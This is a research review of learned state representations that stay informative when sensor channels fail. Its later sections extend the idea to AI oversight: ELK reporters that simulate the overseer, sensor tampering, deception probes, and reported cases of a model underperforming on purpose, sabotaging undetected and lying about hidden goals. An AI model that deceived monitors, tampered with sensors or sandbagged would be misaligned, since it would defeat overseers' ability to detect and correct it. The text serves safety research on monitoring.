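The transition and observation models for a robot with cameras are too complicated to write down, so they have to be learned. Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic State Space Model for Multi-View Reinforcement Learning*, extended the total correlation approach to this problem with a method called Fuse2Control, or F2C. It treats the previous state and action as one more channel. If Xm,t is the reading of channel m at step t and Xt is all the readings together, the reduction in total correlation becomes

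Σ I(Xm,t;Zt) − I(Xt;Zt|Zt−1,Ut−1)

The subtracted term now counts only the information that the new readings add to the state beyond what the previous state and action provided, so the objective favors states that retain earlier information. Suppose the bit Y in the three-sensor example never changes and the previous state already contains it. Keeping Y in the state then adds nothing to the subtracted term, and the score rises from 0.731 bits to 3 × 0.531 = 1.593 bits.

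As with MVTCAE, one can bound this quantity in more than one way. The simplest bound leads to the usual training objective for state-space models, which SLAC, an earlier method, also uses. F2C's bound adds the pull between encoders from MVTCAE:

(M/(M+1)) [C + Σ E log q(xm,t|zt)] − (1/(M+1)) [E D(p‖r0) + Σ E D(p‖rm)]

Here p is the joint encoder, r0 is the transition model and rm is the encoder for channel m alone. The transition model learns to predict the joint state the same way the single-channel encoders do.

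C is a contrastive estimate of the mutual information between the current state and the previous state-action pair. Reconstructing the previous state instead would risk representation collapse.

F2C combines the available channels A by the product rule, with the transition model in place of the fixed prior:

1/σt² = 1/σ0² + Σ 1/σm², with m running over A

If every channel is missing, only the prediction remains. The product can be somewhat overconfident because it counts a prior repeatedly, once in each single-channel encoder's output. A Kalman filter avoids this by using the likelihood of each reading.

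Hwang and colleagues also prove that an encoder that maximises the exact objective keeps enough information for optimal control. If two true states receive the same representation, each action has the same value in both. The theorem assumes that the training data include every action. Its proof also requires the objective to reach an upper bound, which noisy sensors can prevent. For the unchanging bit, reaching the bound requires the readings to carry 1 bit about Y, but three sensors provide only 0.862 bits.

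### How Fuse2Control copes with missing channels

The first test used a simulated two-legged walker with five channels: joint angles, joint speeds, body velocity, foot contact and laser range readings. Hwang and colleagues trained the representation only on complete recordings, then froze it. They then dropped between zero and four randomly chosen channels at each step. For each number of missing channels, they trained a new policy (the rule that chooses actions) by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), and tested it under the same conditions.

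All the methods earned less reward when one channel was missing. In two sample episodes, F2C's total reward was about 280 with every channel and 153 with one missing. In the second episode, the walker's knees often touched the ground, which slowed it down but kept it from falling. F2C clearly outperformed the other methods when two or more channels were missing.

Two of the other methods are effectively F2C with one part removed. MVTCAE lacks the memory that links time steps, and SLAC lacks the pull between encoders. Both did much worse than F2C when channels were missing, so both parts contribute.

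The researchers also added modality dropout to SLAC and chose the best of three dropout rates, which gives a more direct comparison than any available for classifiers. SLAC with dropout matched F2C with up to one channel missing but did worse when more were missing. Since SLAC also maximises a bound on total correlation, this result favours the pull over dropout but doesn't show whether total correlation itself matters.

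The gaps in this test were short because the missing channels changed at every step. A channel's gaps last on average 1.25 steps with one of five channels missing and 5 steps with four missing.

A second task, controlling the traffic lights at four neighbouring junctions, included longer absences. Each junction's signals and traffic densities formed one channel. With at least one junction randomly missing at each step, the original versions of the other methods earned average rewards below 5, while F2C still controlled the traffic reasonably well. Hwang and colleagues then removed junctions for entire recordings and measured the error in reconstructing their data:

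| Method | One junction missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2C | 0.227 | 0.230 | 0.273 |
| SLAC with dropout | 0.559 | 0.530 | 0.471 |
| MVTCAE | 4.821 | 5.720 | 8.474 |

F2C had no earlier readings from the missing junctions, but it could use the history of the other junctions, whose traffic reaches the missing ones a little later. MVTCAE had only the current readings, which contain little information about conditions elsewhere.

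The third set of tests used a simulated robot arm with three cameras, and half of the camera data was missing while the representation and the policy trained together. F2C was clearly best on five of eight tasks and about level with the best method on two. On the eighth, opening a window, a pairwise contrastive method did better. That method keeps only the content that channels share, which loses little here because the three cameras mostly show the same scene. It had done badly with the walker, whose channels measure different things.

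### SMuCo and the hazard that one camera shows

F2C relates each state to the one before it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SMuCo*, apply total correlation to a whole sequence of T steps:

Σ I(Xm,1:T;Z1:T|U1:T) − I(X1:T;Z1:T|U1:T)

Conditioning on the actions means the state's information counts only if the actions don't already provide it. The method trains on a tractable surrogate for this quantity and combines the channels by the product rule. On one walking task, longer sequences gave slightly better results, with little gain beyond 15 steps.

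None of the reported experiments removes a view at test time. On eight standard control tasks, the "views" are random crops of the same image. On a robot manipulation task, Cheng and colleagues trained separate agents with different pairs of cameras and with all three. The three-camera agent scored best, but this doesn't show how it would perform after losing a camera. They mention limited multi-view data only as future work.

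SMuCo's design also gives little reason to expect it to make up for a missing view with information from earlier images. Training uses whole sequences, but the published algorithm computes each state from the current images alone, so the state retains nothing from a view that goes missing. Two terms of the training loss together measure how much the current state adds about the current images beyond the previous state and action, so they do not reward carrying information forward from the previous state.

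Cheng and colleagues assume that information shared between views is relevant to the task and that unshared information is not. This is plausible for a moving background that only one camera records, but not for a hazard that only one camera records. Suppose one camera looks down on a robot arm and another looks from the side, and in 1% of cases a person's hand is behind a box where only the side camera can see it. The penalty is 100 for hitting the hand and 2 for stopping. A policy with information about the hand stops only when the hand is there, so its average penalty is 0.02. Without that information, the best policy never stops, and its average penalty is 1.

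The hand is unique information, so the exact total correlation objective has the same value whether or not the state includes it. Training the encoder on the reward could have made up for this, but SMuCo's published algorithm uses the reward to train only the policy and the value estimates.

### Similarity based on reward

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fused State Representations for Control from Multi-View Observations*, do use the reward to train the encoder. Their method, MFSC, is based on bisimulation, which treats two situations as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards and the same future behaviour. For situations i and j with rewards ri and rj, training moves the distance between their representations towards

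|ri − rj| + γ d(z′i,z′j)

where z′i and z′j are the predicted next states, d is one minus their cosine similarity, and γ is a discount of 0.99. If the hand behind the box leads to a collision and a penalty ten steps later, the difference in reward still contributes 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of its size to the distance. The encoder therefore has a reason to keep the hand even though only one camera shows it, provided that such collisions occur in training and the reward penalises them.

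The paper also bounds the error from merging similar situations. If merged situations lie within ε of each other, the optimal value changes by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where c weights the future in the similarity measure and must be at least γ. When γ and c are both 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε, which is too loose to guarantee much in practice.

MFSC adds a second training task to prepare for missing views. It hides 80% of each image in blocks and trains the network to predict the latent of the complete images, holding that target fixed to discourage collapse. A learned token replaces any view that is missing altogether. Wang and colleagues tested this on three robot arm tasks by removing one of three cameras. MFSC lost less performance than LookCloser, a method based on attention between views. The researchers describe MFSC's performance as comparable to F2C's.

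That comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues copied F2C's results from the earlier paper instead of rerunning it. F2C was missing half of the camera data, whereas MFSC lost one camera in three. MFSC also had only one frame per camera in these tasks, so it could infer a missing view from the other cameras but not from earlier frames. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a state-space model to improve this.

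### Robots that lose a camera partway through a task

*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that even robot-learning methods designed for robustness recover little after a camera fails completely. In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how severely such failures affect GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, two large robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

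Their benchmark, MAIL-Bench, has 900 simulated kitchen scenes covering 18 tasks. The robot first attempts each scene with all its cameras. If it succeeds, the program restarts the scene and permanently cuts off the wrist camera, the third-person cameras or all of them after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the first attempt took. The model receives a flag for each missing camera.

Jiang and colleagues also built a remedy called MINT, which trains the model further with camera views missing from 40% of the episodes and supplies predicted images after a camera fails. If the wrist camera fails, MINT extrapolates the motion in the last frames. If the third-person cameras fail, it uses a world model, which generates new images from earlier ones and the robot's actions. The world model also predicts the wrist view, so MINT can compare that prediction with the real wrist image. If this check or any of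 three others fails, MINT stops using the predicted images for the rest of the episode.

The table gives the share of previously successful scenes in which the robot still succeeded, averaged over five pick-and-place tasks:

| Cameras lost, and when | GR00T | GR00T with MINT | π0.5 | π0.5 with MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist, at 30% | 16.3% | 42.3% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Wrist, at 60% | 34.1% | 67.3% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
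| Third-person, at 30% | 16.5% | 62.2% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
| Third-person, at 60% | 42.4% | 64.7% | 37.5% | 71.3% |
| All, at 30% | 0% | 5.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| All, at 60% | 1.0% | 16.6% | 8.9% | 19.6% |

MINT usually helped, but π0.5 still failed almost every time after losing its wrist camera early. The wrist camera shows the object close up, and the third-person views may not contain enough detail to replace it. When all the cameras failed early, neither model could do much even with MINT.

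Both parts of MINT, practice on missing views and image prediction, helped when the third-person cameras failed early. Averaged over the three groups of tasks, the original GR00T succeeded in 24% of these scenes. The success rate was 32% with additional ordinary training and predicted images, about 41% with practice alone, and 52% with both practice and prediction. When all the cameras failed, prediction made no difference because the program could only extrapolate from the last few frames.

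MINT also raised GR00T's success rate with working cameras from 45.0% to 54.4%. Most of this gain came from the additional training, since equally long training without missing views reached 53.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with missing views may also reduce reliance on superficial cues. It did not lower performance when the cameras worked. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) similarly found that, on six driving and navigation tasks, agents whose world models trained with randomly masked inputs or features scored as well as others or slightly better.

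These percentages are calculated over different sets of scenes, because each model was scored only on scenes it solved with all its cameras. On a physical robot, MINT did better than the original model in every condition with missing cameras, but each task had only 10 trials per condition.

### Brief gaps and permanent loss

If sensor readings are missing only briefly, the state just has to remain usable until they return. *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks* (2026) handles such gaps with a network that forecasts readings from earlier readings and control actions. If several readings in a row are missing, the network uses its own forecasts as input for the next ones.

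With a permanent failure, the outcome depends on what else measures the same quantity. Suppose the cart from the Kalman example has a second position sensor with an error variance of 6. The table compares losing the only sensor with losing the better of the two:

| Steps since the failure | Variance with no sensor left | Variance with the poorer sensor left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.40 |
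| 5 | 6 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 21 | 2.00 |

The variance grows without limit with no sensor but settles at 2 with the poorer sensor, because each new reading then removes as much uncertainty as each movement adds. If the standard deviation of the cart's position estimate must be no more than 2 metres, the cart can continue indefinitely with the poorer sensor but for only three steps with none.

How quickly memory becomes useless also depends on how quickly the world changes. A wall's remembered position stays valid until the wall changes, but past readings of a temperature that keeps returning to its average become less informative with time. Suppose the temperature's deviation from its average shrinks by 10% per step and then receives a random change with a variance of 1, and a thermometer has an error variance of 2. While the thermometer works, the filter's state contains 1.25 bits of information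 about the current temperature. Five steps after the thermometer fails, 0.24 bits remain. After twenty steps, only 0.01 bits remain, and the filter predicts little more than the average temperature.

These calculations assume that the transition model is correct. If the cart's wheels drag and it moves 4.5 metres per step instead of 5, a working sensor keeps the bias down to half a metre. Without a sensor, the bias grows by half a metre per step. After 100 steps it is 50 metres, but the filter's standard deviation is only 10 metres because it accounts for random slip and not for the error in the model.

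Learned models have this problem too. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), prediction error in the latent state grew over 50 steps without new observations. Predicting the effect of a series of actions directly, instead of repeating a one-step prediction, reduced the error and slowed its growth. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a decoder can work well on latents close to real observations but fail on latents predicted many steps ahead. It addresses this by including such latents in the decoder's training. F2C trained on sequences of only 4 to 10 steps, so it was not directly trained to predict across longer gaps.

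Some events begin only after a sensor fails. Suppose a camera last showed an empty area, and at each step there is a 1% chance that a person enters and stays. The probability that someone is there rises to 4.9% after 5 steps without the camera, 18% after 20 and 63% after 100. A good state-space model can track this probability, but memory cannot reveal whether anyone has entered. A state that only preserves the last image would still show an empty area. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that controllers fail to steer away from danger when their latent state poorly captures the quantities that matter for safety.

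## Could this keep an AI system's internal state informative when monitoring fails?

People who run an AI system watch it and its surroundings through cameras, alarms and logs. If one of these fails, a system trained to handle missing channels may still represent in its internal state a hazard that the failed channel used to show. An overseer may then be able to read the hazard from that state, usually with a probe, a small classifier that extracts one fact from a model's internal representation.

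Let Y be whether there is a hazard, and ZA the latent that the model computes from the remaining channels. The first claim is that the mutual information I(Y;ZA) stays high. The second is that a probe g, trained before the failure, still gives the right probability of Y when applied to ZA. If the probe's output is informative, the latent must be too, since g(ZA) cannot contain more information about Y than ZA does. But an informative latent doesn't guarantee an informative probe output. For example, if ZA contains two fair bits and there is a hazard whenever they differ, ZA determines Y, but no linear probe can predict Y from it reliably. Human oversight needs both claims to hold, though a robot that stops by itself could manage with only the first.

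### The argument

The case for both claims rests on five premises:

1. The channel was present in training.
2. The remaining channels, or the system's memory, carry the necessary information.
3. The system recognises the failure, and the failure resembles those in its training.
4. Training retained what matters for safety.
5. A probe still reads the state correctly after the loss.

If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

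Designers can usually satisfy the first premise, because they can install a sensor for training that would be too expensive or fragile for daily use. But that sensor may never record the hazard. A model learns little about fires from a thousand hours of thermal camera footage that shows no fire. Designers can stage or simulate some hazards, such as overheating, but not events that nobody has thought of.

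Because of the data-processing limit, the second premise fails whenever only the lost channel recorded the hazard. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them, and its controller failed badly when neither the wrist camera nor the front camera showed the open end. Designers can look for such blind spots in advance by measuring how well the remaining channels predict the hazard. Memory can cover some of them, as it did in Fuse2Control, if the hazard began before the channel failed or develops predictably.

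### A robot heating wax

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this argument. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. An infrared camera shows the temperature directly, while a colour camera shows only its visible effects, such as melting. The researchers recorded 180 runs under human control, including unsafe ones, and used 140 for training and 40 for evaluation. A program labelled a moment unsafe if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The paper equates this threshold with 77°C, although it also says the recorded temperatures ranged from 57 to 72°C.

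The robot used a latent safety filter, which supervises another controller and overrides it when danger is near. The filter works on the latent state z of a world model. A classifier ℓ(z) gives positive values for safe states and negative ones for unsafe states. A fallback policy tries to keep the robot out of danger, and a value V(z) estimates how well it can do so:

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max_a E V(z′)}

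Here z′ is the state that follows action a, and γ is a discount. Because of the minimum, a single unsafe state along the way lowers the value, however safe the others are. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and allows the action if V there exceeds a threshold (0.3 in this experiment). Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The fallback policy and V learn entirely from futures that the world model generates, so their training data includes the model's errors.

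Kim and colleagues compared three world models. One took only colour images as input, and another took both colour and infrared images. The third, their proposed remedy, took only colour images but also had to reconstruct the infrared images during training. They ran each model 20 times with a controller that just held the pan over the hotplate.

| World model | Uncertainty about safety removed by one frame | False alarms, current state | False alarms, 16 steps ahead | Pan lifted |
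|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | about 22% | 56% | 64% | 15% |
| Colour and infrared | 85% | 1% | 5% | consistently |
| Colour, with infrared as a training target | 15% | 43% | 49% | 100% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of "unsafe" verdicts that were wrong, calculated from the paper's tables of right and wrong verdicts. The last figure in the bottom row requires swapping two of the printed entries, because otherwise the share of unsafe cases would not match the share for the other two models. The paper's F1 scores for the current state, 0.921, 0.999 and 0.955, look closer together because they treat "safe" as the class to detect, and about 90% of the cases are safe. When predicting 16 steps ahead, all three models missed between 18% and 20% of failures.

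The colour-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 39%. Its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, so the fallback policy learned not to lift it. A simulation shows how this can happen. A vehicle on a hot plate looks burnt in the colour images only after it leaves the plate. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where the damage stayed invisible. With infrared input, the filter drove the vehicle off before it overheated. An overseer watching the colour images would have seen nothing wrong with the colour-trained filter's behaviour until it was too late to prevent the damage.

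With the remedy, the robot lifted the pan every time, although a single colour frame contained no more information about safety than before. The improvement came from the history in the latent state and from learning how the wax heats up and how the robot's actions affect it. The filter still could not detect exactly when the wax was about to overheat. It intervened over a wide range of temperatures, often well before the limit, whereas the filter with infrared input usually intervened just before the limit.

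Lifting the pan was the right action in every trial, so a filter that always lifted it immediately would also have achieved the perfect score. Trials also ended when the filter's own classifier reported a failure, so false alarms may have ended some of the colour-only filter's unsuccessful trials. The information estimates come from only four held-out recordings. They are also lower bounds, so a low value may reflect a weak probe as well as an uninformative image.

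Even so, the experiment supports the premise that having a channel in training helps when it is absent in use. It partly supports the premise that the remaining channels carry the necessary information, since colour images and memory were enough to choose a safe action but not to time it well. It does not test how a system performs when it suddenly loses a channel, because the remedy's encoder never received infrared images. Kim and colleagues also didn't use a total correlation objective. Like MVTCAE, their method reconstructs several channels, but it has only one encoder, so there is no pull between encoders. A direct test would train a model on both cameras with that pull, then switch off the infrared camera while the wax is heating.

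### When the failure is itself a warning

In the earlier example, a hazard occurs in 1% of cases, and the sensor, here a camera, fails in half of all hazards but in only 1% of safe cases. In 10,000 cases, it fails during 50 hazards and 99 safe cases, so a failure alone raises the probability of a hazard from 1% to 34%, but a model trained by random deletion would still estimate it at 1%.

The mistake also affects what the model concludes from the other channels. Suppose a microphone picks up a sound that is ten times as likely during a hazard as at other times, whether or not the camera works. The correct probability of a hazard rises from 34% to 83%, but the model's rises from 1% to only 9%. An alarm set to go off at 50% would not go off, even though the model detected that the camera was missing and weighted the sound correctly.

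Designers can correct this without retraining the encoder. If the failure depends only on whether there is a hazard, they can multiply the odds of a hazard by the ratio of the two failure rates, here 50%/1% = 50. They rarely know how often a camera fails during hazards, because both events are rare, but a rough guess is better than none. If the camera actually failed in 10% of hazards, the correct probability of a hazard after a failure would be 9%, and if it failed in 90%, the probability would be 48%, both far above 1%.

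Now suppose the camera fails silently by freezing on a picture of an empty scene, but always shows a hazard correctly when it works. Every safe case and half of the hazards then produce an empty picture, so the correct probability of a hazard given that picture is 0.5%. The table compares how much usable information the camera provides, out of the initial 0.081 bits of uncertainty.

| How the camera fails | Correct probability of a hazard after failure | Usable information |
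|---|---|---|
| With a flag that the model interprets correctly | 34% | 0.067 bits |
| With a flag that the model treats as uninformative | 34%, but the model gives 1% | 0.047 bits |
| By freezing on an empty scene | 0.5%, given the picture alone | at most 0.035 bits |

Even the best possible model cannot tell the frozen picture from a real one without other evidence, such as a conflicting sensor or a prediction from memory. A model that relies entirely on the camera would rule out a hazard in half the cases where one exists. Nothing would make its state less certain, just as the stuck sensor left the product of experts confident in a wrong answer.

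*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a wind gauge that jams and always reads "no wind". A capable agent that learns of the fault would stop relying on the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements, or fall back on how windy it usually is. The example assumes that the agent learns of the fault, which is often the hardest part in practice.

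Recognising a failure is also not enough if the failure leads to inputs unlike those in training. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that it is extremely hard to cover all dangerous situations when training a world model, and that a filter built on it may confidently classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. They propose making the filter account for uncertainty. For a camera failure, designers could also have the system stop or call a person whenever it faces an untested combination of channels. That is safe only where stopping is safe, and frequent false alarms may lead people to switch the feature off.

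### What training retains

A general objective does little to preserve information that matters only for safety. The exact total correlation objective neither rewards nor penalises keeping information about a hazard that only one channel records, and when capacity is limited, it can lead the encoder to keep information about common fog rather than a rare hazard. Designers can add labels for the hazards they care about. In the wax experiment, training on the safety classifier's errors adjusted the whole world model, including the encoder, which encouraged the encoder to keep signs of danger.

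The colour-only model had these labels too and still failed, even though the labels came from the infrared images and so let it learn indirectly from infrared data. With about 10% of moments unsafe, each label contributes at most 0.48 bits of information, while an infrared image shows the temperature across the whole scene. The model that reconstructed the image therefore had far more to learn from than the labels alone.

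Reconstruction also helps when designers cannot list every hazard in advance. A latent that can reproduce the infrared image may later reveal a hot cable, even if nobody labelled cables as dangerous. However, the latent also has to store harmless detail, and a small cable contributes little to the reconstruction error. Designers can give more weight to the regions or events that matter, but only if they have some idea what those are.

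### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the state represents the hazard, an overseer still has to extract that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem, now known as ELK, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence that looks good. Some sequences look good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the model presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere.

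The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The direct translator converts the model's internal representation of what happened into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer.

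The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the video would mislead a person, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes. Adding cameras that watch each other would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might falsify all their readings.

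Friedl and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They consider agents that perform optimally under all the training conditions, and training that rewards only behaviour and does not favour any of these agents over the others. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, this training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of being honest, though the theorem does not show how likely this is. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every optimal agent has to simulate the evaluator. Neither result rules out methods that use the agent's internal state, such as probes.

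A probe can have the same ambiguity, though, because it also learns from labels that people provide. Missing channels make this easier to deal with in one respect: when designers delete a camera from a complete recording, they still know from the full recording whether there was a hazard. They can train and test the probe on partial inputs with correct labels, and penalise it if it reports only what a person would conclude from the remaining channels. The labels cannot rule out a probe that reports what a person would have concluded from all the channels, but that probe goes wrong only when all the channels together would also have misled people.

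Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a pair of worlds with identical observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. If a model computes its latent from the observations alone, the latent has the same distribution in both worlds, so no probe can tell them apart. The vault's predictor has a better chance because its input also includes the planned actions. A system that monitors an AI agent should therefore record the agent's actions in a separate channel that the agent cannot tamper with.

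Instead of using probes, an overseer could use the decoder to reconstruct what the missing camera would have shown. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises a problem with this kind of hypothetical question. An AI system that tampers with every sensor it finds would have tampered with this one too, so the correct reconstruction might show the tampered picture. According to Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a predictor might also, in some sense, not "know" whether people are really smiling or someone has tampered with the sensors. In that case, the problem would lie in the representation itself as well as in the overseer's ability to read it.

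### Probes under changed conditions

Losing a channel can mislead a probe even when the latent is correct. In the earlier Gaussian example with a prior, the latent had a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.167 with both channels, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 with channel 1 alone. Suppose a true value above 2 is dangerous. The probability of danger is then 99.3% with both channels and 7.9% with channel 1 alone. A probe that only checks whether the mean exceeds 2 raises an alarm in the first case but not in the second, where a 7.9% risk may still call for action. A probe that also used the variance could output this probability. A designer could instead train a separate probe, or at least set a separate threshold, for each combination of channels.

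The most direct evidence for the fifth premise is still Hwang and colleagues' PolyMNIST test, in which a classifier trained on latents of complete inputs also worked on latents of partial inputs. But the test measured only the classifier's accuracy, not whether its confidence was well calibrated.

Research on language models has tested probes under other kinds of change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in one model from each of four families, then applied them to two successors of each model. Further training had rotated the relevant direction in the representation by up to 35°, but the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not work on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of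 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by agents that use software tools, also shows the difference between ranking cases and deciding which to flag. The study replayed the actions of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to the second model's internal state. The probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive case scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97.9% of the time. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold gave false alarms on 1%. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one in 33% of honest runs with 20 turns.

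Training data also determine what a probe learns to detect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes. Adding four writing styles to the training data made them work on unseen styles too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe for deception improved AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108, but that choice relied on already knowing the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

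By analogy, designers should train a hazard probe on latents from many combinations of missing channels and test it on combinations held out of training. These language-model studies show how fragile probes can be, but none of them removes a sensor from a multimodal system, so they don't show how probes respond to that loss.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by writing out its reasoning, calling software tools and reading the results. Its tools resemble sensors in that an error is like a missing channel and outdated results are like a silent failure. The overseer has channels too, mainly the written reasoning, the tool logs and the agent's replies. Losing access to the reasoning does not remove information from the agent's internal state, but the overseer may not be able to obtain the same information from that state or from the other records.

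The written reasoning may already be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can more easily control what it writes, and its reasoning is less likely to include evidence of misbehaviour. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that the standard tests include conditions with and without that pressure. OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come mostly from the tests with pressure, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, but it still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the written reasoning.

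Changes in architecture could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its computation without outputting text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

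In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could detect misbehaviour without relying on the model's written reasoning. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They then gave agents ordinary tasks and told some to carry out a hidden side task as well. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

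On 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena test, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. On the larger BashArena test, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes' lead is small, but they cost far less to run. On BashArena, the question had to mention a hidden side task explicitly, because less specific questions caused false alarms in long runs. An overseer who does not know what kind of misbehaviour to ask about might get worse results.

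Another of their tests comes closer to removing a monitoring channel. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but one had been trained to have it. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the remaining transcripts had the same structure and gave a text-only monitor no clue to which denial was false. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.5% and caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

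This result does not show that a model can retain information about a hazard after losing a sensor. Training had stored the hidden goal in the model's parameters, so deleting text from the transcript could not erase it. A tool deleting the wrong file is an event in the current case, so the agent can represent it only if something in its input reveals it. The training transcripts were also mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of them contained written reasoning.

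Designers could use total correlation in such a system in two ways. They could train the agent to keep its state predictable when a tool or document is missing. Or they could train a separate monitor that combines the agent's written reasoning, tool logs and internal activations, using a separate encoder for each and training that pulls the encoders' outputs together. The second option would not require changing a finished agent, and the monitor might still detect sabotage after losing access to the written reasoning.

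However, conditional independence fits these channels poorly because one affects the other, unlike two microphones recording the same voice. An agent reads its own reasoning before it acts, so if the reasoning mentions a file name, the next command probably contains the same name. To explain this dependence, a latent would have to store the file name and many other details in addition to the agent's aim. Deceptive reasoning causes a different problem, because the text is still there but leaves out what matters. A monitor trained only on cases where the reasoning is missing would not have learned to discount reasoning that is present but misleading.

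None of these studies trains a language-model agent or its monitor with a total correlation or conditional independence objective, so it remains a conjecture that the approach extends to such agents. A useful test would compare a monitor trained with one of these objectives to one trained with modality dropout on the same transcripts. The test would remove the reasoning from some runs, replace it with a harmless account in others, and measure how many acts of sabotage each monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate.
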